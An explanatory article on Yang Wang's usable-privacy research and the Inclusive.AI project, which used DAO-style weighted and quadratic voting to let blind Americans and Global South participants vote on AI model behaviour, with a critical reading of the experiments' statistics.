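# Yang Wang and the Inclusive.AI project on democratic decisions about AI

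## Yang Wang's privacy research, from Facebook nudges to tools for blind people

Yang Wang is a professor of information sciences at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. He studies how people protect their privacy and, more recently, who decides how artificial intelligence behaves. He worked with Tanusree Sharma and other researchers to build Inclusive.AI, an online platform where members of the public discuss and vote on how AI models should behave. OpenAI funded the project in 2023. The team first recruited blind Americans and people from the Global South, two groups Wang had already studied for years as a privacy researcher.

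Wang earned his PhD in information and computer science at the University of California, Irvine. He was then a research scientist at CyLab, a security and privacy institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and an assistant professor at Syracuse University before moving to Illinois, according to *Yang Wang*, his faculty profile at the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences. A more recent University of Illinois profile, also titled *Yang Wang*, lists his focus as AI governance and AI safety, particularly for at-risk users.

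Wang's early work already dealt with differences between users. On *Inclusive Privacy and Security*, a web page about his projects, he writes that he and his colleagues reviewed more than 40 national privacy laws and found that the laws limit how a website may process personal data as well as what it may collect. He then built software that could reconfigure a personalized website while it ran to fit each visitor's privacy constraints.

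### Regret and the Facebook nudges

Usable privacy research studies whether ordinary people can understand and use the tools meant to protect their privacy. In a well-known 1999 study, Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar gave people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with the program PGP 5.0, and most could not do it. Lorrie Cranor, who used this example in her 2015 talk *Conducting Usable Security Studies*, worked with Wang at Carnegie Mellon, where their group tested nine of the advertising industry's own tools for limiting online tracking. All nine had serious flaws that kept people from setting them up correctly. Wang concluded that industry self-regulation "was not working for ordinary people."

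*From Facebook Regrets to Facebook Privacy Nudges*, a 2013 law-journal article by Wang, Leon and colleagues, brings together several studies of what people wished they had not posted. In 2011 the team surveyed 321 Facebook users through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. It also interviewed 19 people recruited through the Pittsburgh Craigslist and asked them to keep a diary of their Facebook use for a month. In the survey, 21% of respondents reported regretting a post, compared with 58% of the interviewees. Neither figure is a good estimate for Facebook users at large, because neither sample was random and people recall things in a long interview that they miss when answering a survey question. A second survey, with 492 valid responses, included only people who had a regret to report, so it can help explain the causes of regret but can't show how common it is.

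People regretted posts about drinking, drugs, sex, religion, politics, family quarrels and their employers. One respondent complained about a job interview, then remembered that some former employers were Facebook friends. Another posted religious beliefs under a name tied to a business, and people who disagreed left the business bad reviews. Someone else congratulated a friend on a pregnancy when the friend had only gained weight. Cranor groups the causes into three types: the user was too angry or excited to think, misjudged how others would take the post, or forgot who could see it.

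The team's remedy was the privacy nudge, a small change to an interface that prompts people to think before they disclose something, without forbidding it. The idea comes from behavioral economics, where Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized it. A roadside sign that shows drivers their speed is a nudge because it encourages them to slow down without forcing them to. In *Privacy Nudges for Social Media* (2013), Wang, Leon and colleagues built one nudge for each cause of regret.

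The picture nudge showed five profile photos under the text box as soon as the user began to type. The software picked them at random from everyone who could see the post, and added a line stating how wide that audience was. The timer nudge held each post for ten seconds after the user clicked "Post", with buttons to cancel it, edit it or publish it at once. The sentiment nudge used the same countdown and also rated the post's tone. It looked up the post's words in a list of 2,477 English words and phrases that people had rated from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), computed a weighted sum, and displayed a message, for example that other people might perceive the post as negative.

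Twenty-one people completed the trial, which ran for about three weeks in Pittsburgh and Syracuse in the summer of 2012. A browser plug-in recorded each person's ordinary posting for about 11 days and then displayed one of the three nudges for about 12. Thirteen participants gave interviews afterwards.

Some of them clearly did change what they posted. One woman canceled a snide remark because a colleague's face came up beneath it. Another saw a face she did not recognize and narrowed the audience for her post. A third, after a negative verdict on "damn the Steelers rock," settled for "dang." But the individual counts that Wang and colleagues published, added up by nudge, do not give a clear picture:

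| Nudge | Users | Posts before the nudge | Posts with the nudge | Largest change in one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 6 | 215 | 281 | 47 to 116 |
| Timer | 7 | 249 | 108 | 114 to 17 |
| Sentiment | 8 | 215 | 141 | 69 to 24 |

One man accounts for the whole rise in posting in the picture group, and another for about two-thirds of the fall in the timer group. The second man also complained that the application "was eating my posts." Changes at Facebook had caused a fault that temporarily kept posts from appearing, and it affected the timer and sentiment groups, the same two in which posting fell. The counts of sensitive content are also hard to interpret. The woman whose posts dropped from 69 to 24 had 13 instances of sensitive content before the nudge and seven with it, which is fewer in total but more per post.

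The team acknowledged these limits, did not claim a causal effect and ran no statistical tests, although in the introduction to the law-journal article, Wang and colleagues report no statistically significant effect in their logs, which would normally imply a test. The trial also could not measure regret directly, because few posts lead to regret and fewer still do so within three weeks. People who let researchers monitor their Facebook activity probably also worry less about privacy than most.

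Users found the ten-second wait annoying when they already knew what they wanted to say. They disliked the sentiment nudge most because it missed sarcasm and context and made them feel judged. After one warning, a man said he now wanted to post a lot of bad words to see how Facebook would react. Several people stopped paying attention to the nudges after a few days.

For a second trial, published in 2014, the team dropped the sentiment feedback and combined the audience reminder with the timer. Twenty-eight people took part over six weeks, and this time the researchers checked daily for Facebook changes that would break the software. Kafalı (2017) gives the main numbers in *Usable Privacy*, a university lecture. Twenty-four of the 28 hovered over the profile pictures to inspect them at least three times. Nearly everyone used "Post Now" to skip the countdown at least once, and more often for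 status updates (64%) than for comments (25%). Eighteen people edited a comment during the wait, but only five edited a status update. Users canceled less than 1% of all posts.

That last figure doesn't necessarily mean the nudges failed, because a nudge that stopped only the posts people would have regretted would also stop very few. The participants' attitudes are more informative. Fourteen liked the nudges, ten disliked them and four were indifferent. Of the 11 who interacted with them often, seven had a negative view. Wang concludes that reminders about the audience can prevent unintended disclosures without much burden, while people find a delay both helpful and annoying. Cranor acknowledged that it was still difficult to measure a significant change in behavior with so small a sample. Kafalı also raises the possibility that people behave differently simply because they know they are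 in a study.

Trials with 21 and 28 people can reveal problems that the designers did not foresee and show that a nudge sometimes works as intended, but not how often it works or whether it still works after a year. In *Nudges for Privacy and Security*, Acquisti, Adjerid and colleagues (2017) reviewed the wider research on nudges and discussed their benefits, shortcomings and ethical problems. Wang and five of his eleven co-authors had worked on the Facebook studies, so the review was not independent. In 2021, researchers still did not know which kinds of nudge work best or how several nudges interfere with one another.

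Wang's later work on nudges relied less on a general idea of what people should keep private. He and Corey Jackson designed a notice for people installing phone apps that showed the user's stated attitude to privacy alongside the app's riskiness. Users who did not much mind sharing data could still go ahead. Wang reports that in an online experiment simulating Android app installation, people who saw this notice acted more in line with their own attitudes than people who saw several existing kinds of notice.

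### From the typical user to blind users

The team had designed the Facebook trials around a fairly specific user. For the first, they recruited native English speakers who used the Chrome browser and whose average age was 24. The picture nudge also required users to be able to see. Kafalı explains that the designers had at first planned a sentence giving the number of people who could read a post, then put photos in front of it because people respond more strongly to identifiable individuals than to a number. A row of faces is little help to a blind person using a screen reader, which is software that reads the text on a screen aloud.

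Wang began studying security for people with visual impairments while he was at Syracuse, starting with how they log in. He and his students watched participants log in to their computers, phones and websites, interviewed them as they did it, and broke the task into steps. The participants ran into the limits of their assistive software, lost a noticeable amount of time and struggled with confusing login challenges.

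The group used these observations to design UniPass, a password manager that runs on a smart device, and tested it with visually impaired users against two other password managers, LastPass and StrongPass. Wang reports that UniPass outperformed both. An independent test would carry more weight, because the group ran the comparison itself and filed for a patent on the work. Still, the result fits the group's observation that the obstacles lay in the design of the login, since a different design removed some of them.

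UniPass helps a person who is managing alone, while *Cooperative Privacy and Security*, which Wang published with Hayes, Kaushik and Price in 2019, is about people with visual impairments and their allies, the people who help them. Standard security advice is to keep passwords to yourself and trust no one with your accounts, which leaves little room for such help. The paper won a privacy award at the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security, the field's specialist conference.

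Several tools from Wang's group have "Ally" in their names or involve an ally in their design. WebAlly (2021) lets a blind user transfer a visual CAPTCHA to another person. These CAPTCHAs are picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. ImageAlly (2023) combines human help with AI to find and redact private content in photographs. A blind person photographing a medicine bottle, for example, cannot see whether a bank letter is lying next to it.

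By 2025 generative AI had become another possible source of help. In *Visual Privacy Management with Generative AI for Blind and Low Vision People*, Sharma, Wang and six colleagues studied how blind and low-vision people use it. A friend who checks a photo for private content will see that content, and an AI service that runs on a company's servers will receive it. Blind users therefore have to decide whom to trust with a photo before they can find out what is in it, a choice sighted users rarely face.

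### The argument for inclusive privacy and security

Wang argues from this work that designers usually have a generic population in mind, so their tools often fall short for people who differ from it. His examples are children, older adults, people with disabilities, activists, journalists, victims of crime or domestic violence, and people from non-Western or developing countries. According to the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *Wang presents inclusive privacy research at HFES2020* (2020), a panel he joined that year added children in foster care and transgender people. He calls the program "inclusive privacy and security," and its goal is to design for the widest possible range of people.

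Wang draws on disability studies and critical race theory, particularly intersectionality, the idea that people who belong to several disadvantaged groups can face problems that none of those groups faces separately. He combines observation with co-design, in which the people who will use a tool help to design it. He presented this work at Carnegie Mellon in 2017 and at Irvine and the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security in 2018, in talks titled "The Third Wave? Inclusive Privacy and Security." Before a workshop at Facebook's headquarters, he welcomed the company's efforts to make its privacy tools work for more people, "particularly those from marginalized groups," according to the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *Wang to discuss inclusive privacy at Facebook headquarters*.

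The login study directly supports the claim that generic tools fail particular groups. UniPass suggests that designers can serve a group better by studying it closely. But the researchers designed UniPass after watching blind users, rather than having blind users design it, so the case for co-design has to rest on other work, such as a study in which Wang's group asked ordinary people to invent privacy protections for internet-connected homes. The participants favored simple measures: keeping the data in the house, disconnecting from the internet, and adding a private mode. The study did not test whether homes built that way would protect people better.

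One objection is that groups need different things. Five faces may hold a sighted user's attention better than a sentence does, while a blind user needs the sentence. Offering both solves that problem, though it costs money and adds clutter. Login time limits are harder to settle, because a longer limit helps someone who uses a screen reader but also gives more time to a thief who has picked up the phone. With enough groups, somebody has to decide whose needs come first, and a company with a limited budget will be tempted to favor the largest group, which would mean designing for a generic user again.

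Wang's short statement of the program has no rule for resolving such conflicts, but one of his earlier projects suggests a partial answer. Camera drone pilots and the people they fly over want different things, and many pilots said in interviews that they thought the privacy worries were exaggerated. Wang and his colleagues therefore surveyed both groups about eight possible safeguards. Owner registration and automatic face blurring had the most support from both, and Wang argues that safeguards both groups accept are more likely to be adopted. Looking for shared preferences doesn't help when the two sides want incompatible things, and it can leave a small group with whatever protections the larger one will tolerate.

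Wang's project page uses the phrase "under-studied or marginalized," while the Inclusive.AI team later used "underserved groups" for people whom technology design tends to neglect. In the project's first experiment, these groups were blind people in the United States and people from the Global South. Wang had also studied people from the Global South before. In 2011 he and two colleagues published a survey of 924 social network users in the United States, China and India. The Americans were the most concerned about privacy in general, but they were the least interested in hiding their information from particular people, such as co-workers.

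Sharma had also studied both groups. In 2023 she was first author of two papers with Wang. One was about how people in Bangladesh and India experience targeted advertising, and the other was about a collection of images showing private content, which the researchers had made with blind people.

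## How Inclusive.AI was built and the voting rules it borrowed

Inclusive.AI took its voting system from decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, which Wang and Sharma were already studying when OpenAI funded the platform. A DAO is an online organization whose members decide by voting with tokens under rules written in software on a blockchain. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep, which makes it hard for any one of them to change an entry unnoticed. The first DAO, called The DAO, was a venture fund whose investors voted on what to finance. Hackers soon drained it of $50 million, as Sharma, Kwon and colleagues (2023) recount in *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice*.

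### How DAOs work in practice

That study covers ten DAOs founded between 2019 and 2022. The team interviewed eight organizers and members individually (the paper's introduction gives the number as ten), held two group sessions with DAO experts, read the DAOs' code and analyzed their voting records.

A decision in a DAO starts with a proposal, for example to make a payment or change the software. Many DAOs restrict who can submit one. CompoundDAO, which governs a cryptocurrency lending system, required 25,000 of its tokens, while dxDAO let anyone propose. Members then have two to seven days to vote, usually with one vote per token, and in some DAOs they can delegate their votes. A proposal also has to reach a quorum, the minimum voting power needed to pass it, which was 400,000 tokens at CompoundDAO. Some DAOs add a waiting period before the decision takes effect.

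If members vote on the blockchain itself, the software can carry out the result automatically. Five of the ten DAOs voted off the blockchain, often through a website called Snapshot, because voting there is free. People then have to carry out the result themselves. In four of those five DAOs, a small group did this using a shared wallet that makes a payment only when enough of them sign.

The team used two main measures of how evenly a DAO shares out voting power. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income, adds up the differences between every voter's tokens and every other voter's: G = Σᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σxᵢ), where n is the number of voters and xᵢ is the number of tokens that voter i holds. It is 0 if everyone has the same number and close to 1 if one voter has nearly all of them. The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of voters who could together control the outcome.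 Six of the ten DAOs show the range:

| DAO | Participation rate | Voters analyzed | Gini | Voters needed for control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompoundDAO | 1.8% | 2,483 | 0.98 | 15 |
| BitDAO | 1.3% | 284 | 0.96 | 6 |
| dxDAO | 5.8% | 278 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Bankless DAO | 43% | 3,234 | 0.70 | 268 |
| MolochDAO | 50.8% | 15 | 0.73 | 2 |
| Proof of Humanity | 8.8% | 3,086 | 0.05 | 1,448 |

Proof of Humanity is the exception because it gives each person one vote. Its voting power also became more evenly spread over time, while voting power in five DAOs that tied votes to tokens became more concentrated. Despite equal votes, fewer than one in ten of Proof of Humanity's members took part.

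One interviewee said that proposals often missed the quorum without the largest token holders, known as whales, so sponsors would lobby them for votes. Another said that many members follow the whales without reading the proposal, and recalled not voting against one proposal because "my reputation would be on the line." At CompoundDAO, proposals from companies and well-known figures passed 88.9% of the time, compared with 50% for those from ordinary members. Companies may also write better proposals or sound out other members first, so token holdings alone may not explain the gap.

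Sharma, Henry Wang and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to 100 DAOs in *Future of Algorithmic Organization*. Yang Wang co-authored both this study and the earlier one. At the time of the 2024 study, there were more than 13,000 DAOs with $24.5 billion in their treasuries. The team randomly sampled DAOs from 2,391 on an analytics site, balancing the sample by purpose, treasury size, voting system and type of token, and collected their voting records automatically.

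The average Gini coefficient was 0.794. When the team also counted how often each person voted, it rose to 0.857, because in many DAOs the people with the most tokens voted more often. Voting power was significantly more concentrated in DAOs with tradable tokens than in those whose tokens had no market. It also tended to be more concentrated in DAOs for investment and finance than in those for research or social causes.

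The link with tradable tokens is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the main result suggests. The link appears in the Gini coefficient but not consistently in the other measures. In a follow-up regression, Sharma and colleagues call a result with a p-value of 0.807 significant and one with a p-value below 0.001 insignificant, so they probably swapped the two numbers. An investment club also differs from a charity in many ways besides its tokens.

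The Gini coefficient can also mislead because it covers only the people who voted. A committee whose members all have equal votes scores 0, the most equal score possible, however many people it excludes. In the sample of 100, Graph Protocol's council has a Gini coefficient of 0, and Sharma and colleagues list it among the most decentralized. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), an outside study of 48 DAOs, excluded Graph Protocol because only a small subset of its users can vote.

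### Why the team chose a DAO for AI

The team used DAOs as a model for giving neglected groups a say over AI, even though DAOs have low turnout and a few people control them. Its first reason is that AI companies make most decisions about their models alone and document them poorly, while a DAO has published rules and a voting record that outsiders can inspect. DAO software also makes it easy to swap voting rules and compare the results, which is useful for an experiment.

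The team also thought designers could fix some of the faults. In the first DAO study, they recommended separating voting power from money, for example with tokens that people cannot sell, votes earned through reputation, or one vote per person. For DAOs that already had tradable tokens, they suggested quadratic voting, which makes each additional vote cost more tokens than the last. The researchers followed much of this advice in Inclusive.AI. They gave participants their tokens, so nobody could buy influence.

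This is a reasonable answer to concentrated power, but it does less to raise turnout. The researchers paid participants, $40 each in the first experiment, and a public version of the platform would have to attract voters some other way. The approach also leaves open who would carry out the decision. A DAO's software can spend the DAO's own money, but it cannot retrain a company's model. In the study of 100 DAOs, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that extending DAO governance to technologies outside the blockchain is a challenge. OpenAI would therefore have to carry out the vote, as the people with the shared wallet do, but it had not agreed to be bound by the result.

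### The OpenAI grant and the Be My AI case

OpenAI launched its Democratic Inputs to AI program in 2023 with a call for experiments in how the public could help decide the rules that AI systems follow. It received nearly 1,000 applications, chose ten teams and gave each $100,000.

According to the University of Illinois project page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, the Inclusive.AI team came from three universities. Wang worked at Illinois with Yun Huang, who studies crowdsourcing and accessibility, and Sharma, then a doctoral student. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had worked with them on the DAO studies. Sunny Liu and Jeff Hancock came from Stanford's Social Media Lab. The page also names teenagers and people of color as target groups, but the first experiment did not recruit specifically for either.

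The team's main example of a decision that users should have had a say in came from Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers who tell them what their phone camera shows. Its Be My AI feature uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe photos instead. In *Inclusive.AI*, their report on the project, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues write that the service stopped describing people in photos without consulting its users, which led to a public outcry among blind people. They write that the change was so sudden that some users could no longer do their routine work.

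Sharma and colleagues treat this as a design decision about privacy, which is harder to settle by vote because the people in the photos also have an interest in the outcome. A vote among blind users would leave those people out, while in a vote open to everyone, sighted people would heavily outnumber the users who depend on the feature. The team proposed giving underrepresented groups extra voting power on some questions. Someone would still have to decide which groups get it, on which questions, and how much.

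### From sign-up to vote

Participants signed up for Inclusive.AI with an email address. A service called Web3Auth then created a blockchain wallet for each of them, so they did not need to know anything about cryptocurrency. The wallet gave each person a way to sign votes digitally and an address that could hold voting tokens.

Participants next chatted with an AI about a disputed output. In the first experiment, the output was an image that OpenAI's DALL·E had generated for the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO." The system asked participants whether they would want the scene presented differently, and they could answer "yes," "no" or "maybe." The AI then asked questions to clarify what they valued. For the second experiment, which Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) describe in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, the team replaced the image with GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from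 a 2020 US presidential debate.

Participants then joined a group discussion, where they could raise their own topics or use suggestions the researchers prepared from pilot studies. This was the main chance for deliberation, meaning structured discussion in which people hear reasons and other views before they decide. The AI chat could help someone work out an opinion, but it did not expose them to anyone who disagreed.

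Finally, they voted. The first experiment had a single proposal, "Update Current AI Model," with four options:

1. Keep the current model unchanged.
2. Draw on more information about the user.
3. Record each user's preferences and follow them.
4. Attach flags or tags to requests.

Each participant divided their tokens among the options and pressed a button to cast their vote. Web3Auth signed the vote, and the platform passed it to Snapshot, where each experimental group had its own voting space.

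The voting tokens were on Optimism, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, while the chats and discussions were not on a blockchain. The team has given conflicting accounts of where the votes were recorded. The first DAO study and the project report both describe Snapshot as an off-chain system. But Sharma, Potter and colleagues write in *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (2026) that the platform records votes and proposals on the blockchain. The earlier description is probably accurate, since Snapshot collects signed messages instead of blockchain transactions.

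The difference matters because the team presents the blockchain as a protection against interference. A signature can show that a vote came from a particular wallet, but an off-chain system still relies on someone to store the votes and count them properly. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a paper on democracy in DAOs, warns that with this cheaper approach the database may not be tamper-proof and the organization may not honor the vote. Even a perfect record of the Inclusive.AI votes would not have bound OpenAI, which was free to ignore the result.

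Participants did not write the options they voted on. Sharma and colleagues say that the four choices came from participants' conversations with the AI and with each other, but the researchers had to turn those conversations into a ballot. For the debate video, they drew the options from 20 pilot studies. The project report says in one place that everyone could make proposals, but then lists user proposals as a future feature. CompoundDAO's 25,000-token threshold kept most of its members from making proposals, and no Inclusive.AI participant could make one during the experiments.

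The wording of a ballot can affect which option wins. Options 2 and 3 both adapt images to the individual user, so people who favor personalization might split their support between them, while people who want no change have only one option.

### Weighted and quadratic voting

The team tested two ways of counting votes. In weighted voting, each voter divides tokens among the options, and each token counts as one vote. The papers on the first experiment also call this ranked voting, although voters didn't have to rank the options. In quadratic voting, a person's votes for an option equal the square root of the tokens they put on it, so 4 tokens give 2 votes and 100 tokens give 10.

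The team combined each method with two ways of distributing voting power. The equal distribution gave everyone the same number of tokens, and the 20/80 distribution gave 20% of the people 80% of the tokens.

A made-up vote with ten people and 1,000 tokens shows how the rules interact. Under 20/80, two voters have 400 tokens each and the other eight have 25 each. If the two back option X and the eight back option Y, X wins 800 to 200 under weighted voting. Under quadratic voting, each of the two has 20 votes and each of the eight has 5, so the result is a 40–40 tie. The large holders still have more influence per person, but their advantage falls from 16:1 to 4:1.

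The 20/80 distribution of tokens in this example is less unequal than what the team had typically found in practice. Its Gini coefficient is 0.6, well below the average of 0.794 in the team's sample of 100 DAOs.

The team gives two reasons for testing 20/80, and they have opposite implications for quadratic voting. The 2024 paper describes it as a simulation of the influence of early adopters, in which case quadratic voting usefully limits their power. The 2026 article also presents unequal power as a way to protect minorities, for instance when a feature mainly benefits people with visual impairments. Quadratic voting would then remove much of that protection. If the two large holders in the example were blind users voting on Be My AI, they would win under weighted voting but only tie under quadratic voting.

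The papers also recommend quadratic voting itself to help minorities. The project report says that it lets them influence outcomes on topics they care about, while ordinary ways of adding up votes tend to work against strongly held minority views. A second made-up example shows why quadratic voting need not help a minority. Ten people have 100 tokens each. Four want to keep the current model and put all their tokens on option 1. The other six prefer personalization, and each puts 64 tokens on option 3 and 36 on option 2.

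| Option | Tokens spent | Weighted votes | Quadratic votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the current model | 4 × 100 | 400 | 4 × 10 = 40 |
| 2. Draw on more information about the user | 6 × 36 | 216 | 6 × 6 = 36 |
| 3. Record and follow each user's preferences | 6 × 64 | 384 | 6 × 8 = 48 |

The minority wins under weighted voting and loses under quadratic voting. The square root makes each further token on the same option worth less, so people who concentrate their tokens get fewer votes. Each of the four gets 10 votes for 100 tokens, while each of the six gets 14. A minority with one strong preference is likely to concentrate its tokens.

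The minority gets a larger share of the votes here, 40 to 48, than it would in an ordinary election, where each person could choose only one option and the four would lose 4 to 6. The usual argument for quadratic voting also depends on people voting on several issues and being able to save their tokens for the ones they care about most. Suppose the same ten people each had 100 tokens to spend across four separate proposals. If six of them spent 25 tokens on each and the other four spent all 100 on one, the four would win that one by 40 votes to 30. With one vote per person on each proposal, they would lose it. But each Inclusive.AI experiment had only one proposal, so participants had no other proposal to save their tokens for.

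The margins also depend on how Snapshot, the software that counted the votes, reports the totals. The team's papers give the square-root rule, but not Snapshot's own counting method. In quadratic funding, a related method for sharing out grants, the software adds the square roots for each project and then squares the total. Counting votes that way would not change the winner in either example, but it would make the margin much wider, turning 48 to 40 into 2,304 to 1,600.

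Another weakness of quadratic voting is that people can gain votes by opening extra accounts, which would be easy with email sign-up. One wallet with 400 tokens gives 20 votes, but the same tokens split among 16 wallets give 80. This matters less in an experiment, where the researchers could screen participants and hand out the tokens themselves. For a public version, the team suggests checking people's identity with biometrics or physical documents. That would make cheating harder but weaken the anonymity that the team counts among the advantages of a DAO.

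## What the two Inclusive.AI experiments found

The team ran the first experiment in two rounds. Round 1 had 102 people from Global South countries, including Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria. Round 2 had 75 blind people in the United States. Sharma and colleagues published the full results in the journal *Scientific Reports* in March 2026, following their 2023 project report.

Participants discussed the image of the nurse and the CEO and voted on the four options for the image model. The platform randomly assigned each person to one of four setups, each combining a voting method with a distribution of tokens. Random assignment is the main strength of the design because it makes the four groups similar on average.

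### Who took part

The team has published three different sample sizes: 177 participants in the 2026 article, 183 in the 2023 report by Sharma and colleagues (with 81 in round 2), and 235 on the University of Illinois project page. The demographic percentages are the same in 2023 and 2026, but they fit a sample of 184 rather than 177 or 183. For example, the published share aged 25 to 34 is 45.11%, which is 83 of 184 people.

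The introduction to the 2026 article calls the participants "177 US internet users," although most of them were in the Global South round. *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*, a news article from Penn State, Sharma's current university, describes them as coming "from around the world."

The team recruited through its own contacts, a Facebook page and direct messages. About half of the participants used AI tools almost daily, and 73% had at least a bachelor's degree. Sharma and colleagues write that the groups reflect the demographic proportions of blind users and people from the Global South, but recruiting this way can't ensure that they do.

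### How people voted on the image model

The table gives the average share of tokens that people in each setup put on each option.

| Group and setup | People | Keep current model | Use more user information | Record and follow preferences | Add flags or tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South, quadratic, equal | 26 | 16% | 16% | 32% | 26% |
| Global South, quadratic, 20/80 | 24 | 9% | 15% | 34% | 26% |
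| Global South, weighted, equal | 27 | 15% | 25% | 32% | 21% |
| Global South, weighted, 20/80 | 25 | 11% | 28% | 30% | 23% |
| Blind US, quadratic, equal | 20 | 12% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Blind US, quadratic, 20/80 | 19 | 11% | 21% | 32% | 34% |
| Blind US, weighted, equal | 18 | 5% | 18% | 36% | 41% |
| Blind US, weighted, 20/80 | 18 | 11% | 28% | 38% | 22% |

Few people wanted to keep the model as it was. Participants from the Global South gave the most tokens to recorded preferences in all four setups. Blind participants preferred flags or tags in three setups and recorded preferences in the fourth. These averages count everyone equally, so they are not election results. In an actual 20/80 vote, the large token holders would have more influence.

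The team tested whether the counting method affected how people divided their tokens, using a test that compares all four shares at once. In round 1 the p-value was 0.022, below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. If the method made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. In round 2 the p-value was 0.37, so there was no clear effect.

Most of the round 1 effect came from one option, "use more user information", which received about 27% of people's tokens under weighted voting but only about 15% under quadratic voting. Quadratic voting rewards people for spreading their tokens, but that doesn't obviously explain the drop. About half of the difference didn't go to any other option. The average shares add up to only 90% and 84% in the two quadratic groups, compared with 93% in both weighted groups, so some people may have left tokens unspent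 or not voted at all. Quadratic voting may therefore have confused some participants rather than changed their preferences.

The p-value for the voting method in round 1 rose to 0.107 when the team allowed the method's effect to differ between equal and 20/80 power. This is weaker evidence against the effect than it looks. Because of how the team coded the setups, the new p-value compares quadratic and weighted voting only for the 49 people with 20/80 power, about half of the round's participants.

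The distribution of power had no clear effect in either round (p = 0.63 and 0.40). In a further analysis of round 2, Sharma and colleagues compared equal and 20/80 power among the 36 blind participants who used weighted voting. They call the effect of power significant at p = 0.08, which is above the usual cutoff. The share for flags or tags was 41% with equal power and 22% with 20/80. The gap is large enough to justify testing again with more people, but a sample of 36 is too small to establish it.

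The results also don't show that the counting method matters to people from the Global South but not to blind Americans. Round 2 was smaller, and the team didn't report a test of whether the effect differed between the rounds.

### How democratic the process felt

Participants liked the process. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated it 6.23 on average for being enjoyable or meaningful and 5.80 for how much they trusted it to reflect public consensus. The article presents these as averages for all 177 people, but the published breakdown of answers fits only 138 people. If the other 39 or so skipped the questions, the averages may be too favorable.

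To compare the setups, the team used 5-point ratings, including V-Dem items, which are survey questions adapted from the Varieties of Democracy project. The original project measures how democratic countries are. The main differences were:

| Rating | Comparison | Difference in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting was fair | Quadratic minus weighted | +0.39 | 0.037 |
| Political equality | Quadratic minus weighted | +0.26 | 0.058 |
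| Liberal democracy | Quadratic minus weighted | −0.21 | 0.059 |
| Participatory democracy | Quadratic minus weighted | −0.22 | 0.044 |
| Civil liberties | Quadratic minus weighted | −0.20 | 0.022 |
| Good at maintaining order | Quadratic minus weighted | −0.33 | 0.031 |
| Electoral democracy | Equal minus 20/80 | +0.28 | 0.001 |
| Power could lead to unexpected outcomes | Equal minus 20/80 | −0.97 | below 0.001 |
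| Decisive | Equal minus 20/80 | −0.43 | below 0.001 |
| Good at maintaining order | Equal minus 20/80 | −0.31 | 0.046 |

Quadratic voting also increased people's sense of having a voice more when everyone had the same number of tokens. Its effect on that rating was 0.62 points larger with equal power than with the 20/80 distribution (p = 0.003). The pattern was similar for deliberative democracy (0.60 points, p = 0.033).

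Sharma and colleagues report higher ratings for decisiveness and order, but all three differences are negative. Reversed wording could explain the result for decisiveness. *From Experts to the Public* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024) includes the full questionnaire for the second experiment, in which participants rated whether the process was "indecisive," so a lower score is better. But the statement about order in that questionnaire is worded positively. If participants in the first experiment saw the same wording, both quadratic voting and equal power made the process seem less orderly, the opposite of the published conclusion.

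There is also a risk of false positives because the team compared the setups on 23 ratings. For each comparison, about one p-value would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the voting rules had no effect. The team doesn't mention a correction for this in the main text. A strict correction for 23 tests would lower the cutoff to about 0.002. The effects of equal power on electoral democracy, decisiveness and unexpected outcomes would still pass, although the direction of the decisiveness result is uncertain. The result for having a voice would narrowly miss the cutoff, and none of the differences between quadratic and weighted voting would pass.

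Some of the lower ratings for quadratic voting are also hard to explain. The second experiment's questionnaire measured participatory democracy partly by whether people felt they could influence the model "beyond just voting," and civil liberties partly by whether they felt free to speak without fear. All four setups had the same AI chat and group discussion, so the way the platform counted votes should have made little difference to either rating.

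The ratings may partly measure general trust in AI companies. People who expected OpenAI to act if something went wrong also tended to rate the process higher on the rule of law. The correlation was 0.33, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. (The 2023 report names OpenAI here, while the 2026 article has "AI actors.")

Most figures for perceptions are the same in 2023 and 2026, even though the reported sample shrank by six. One exception is the p-value for political equality under quadratic voting, which fell from 0.068 to 0.058 while the difference stayed the same.

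### What participants said about stereotypes

Neither group objected to stereotypes outright. Several participants thought it was reasonable to show the nurse as a woman because most nurses are women. One American put the figure at 86% but also wanted several images to choose from. A participant from the Global South said all the nurses in their country were women, "so AI is right in my response." A few others thought representing different people mattered more than statistical accuracy.

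People in both groups wanted more control, such as the ability to edit part of an image. Some asked for a description of the image and the reasons behind it. Others worried that a model that adapted to each user would expose them to fewer cultures and experiences or misuse their personal data. These worries are a serious objection to recording preferences, the most popular option in the Global South groups.

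Participants from the Global South were more willing than the Americans to accept a "middle ground," with some variety but not so many images that users would get confused. The Americans wanted the AI to be either fully accurate or open about its mistakes. Some participants from the Global South also judged whether the scene was socially appropriate. One found it strange that the nurse stood so close to the CEO, which would have looked normal if the CEO were a patient.

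In their discussion, Sharma and colleagues write that Americans were less tolerant of images showing nurses as women. Their results don't support this, since the Americans' objection was to inaccuracy. The differences between the groups also can't be attributed to nationality, because disability could explain them. All the Americans were blind, and the team had not recruited the Global South group for blindness.

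The quotations need some caution. One disabled participant doubted that developers would follow the vote. The reasons given are the influence of "others" and "time limits" in the 2023 version of the quotation, but "commercial needs" and "time constraints" in the 2026 version, so at least one version is not the participant's exact words.

### The presidential debate experiment

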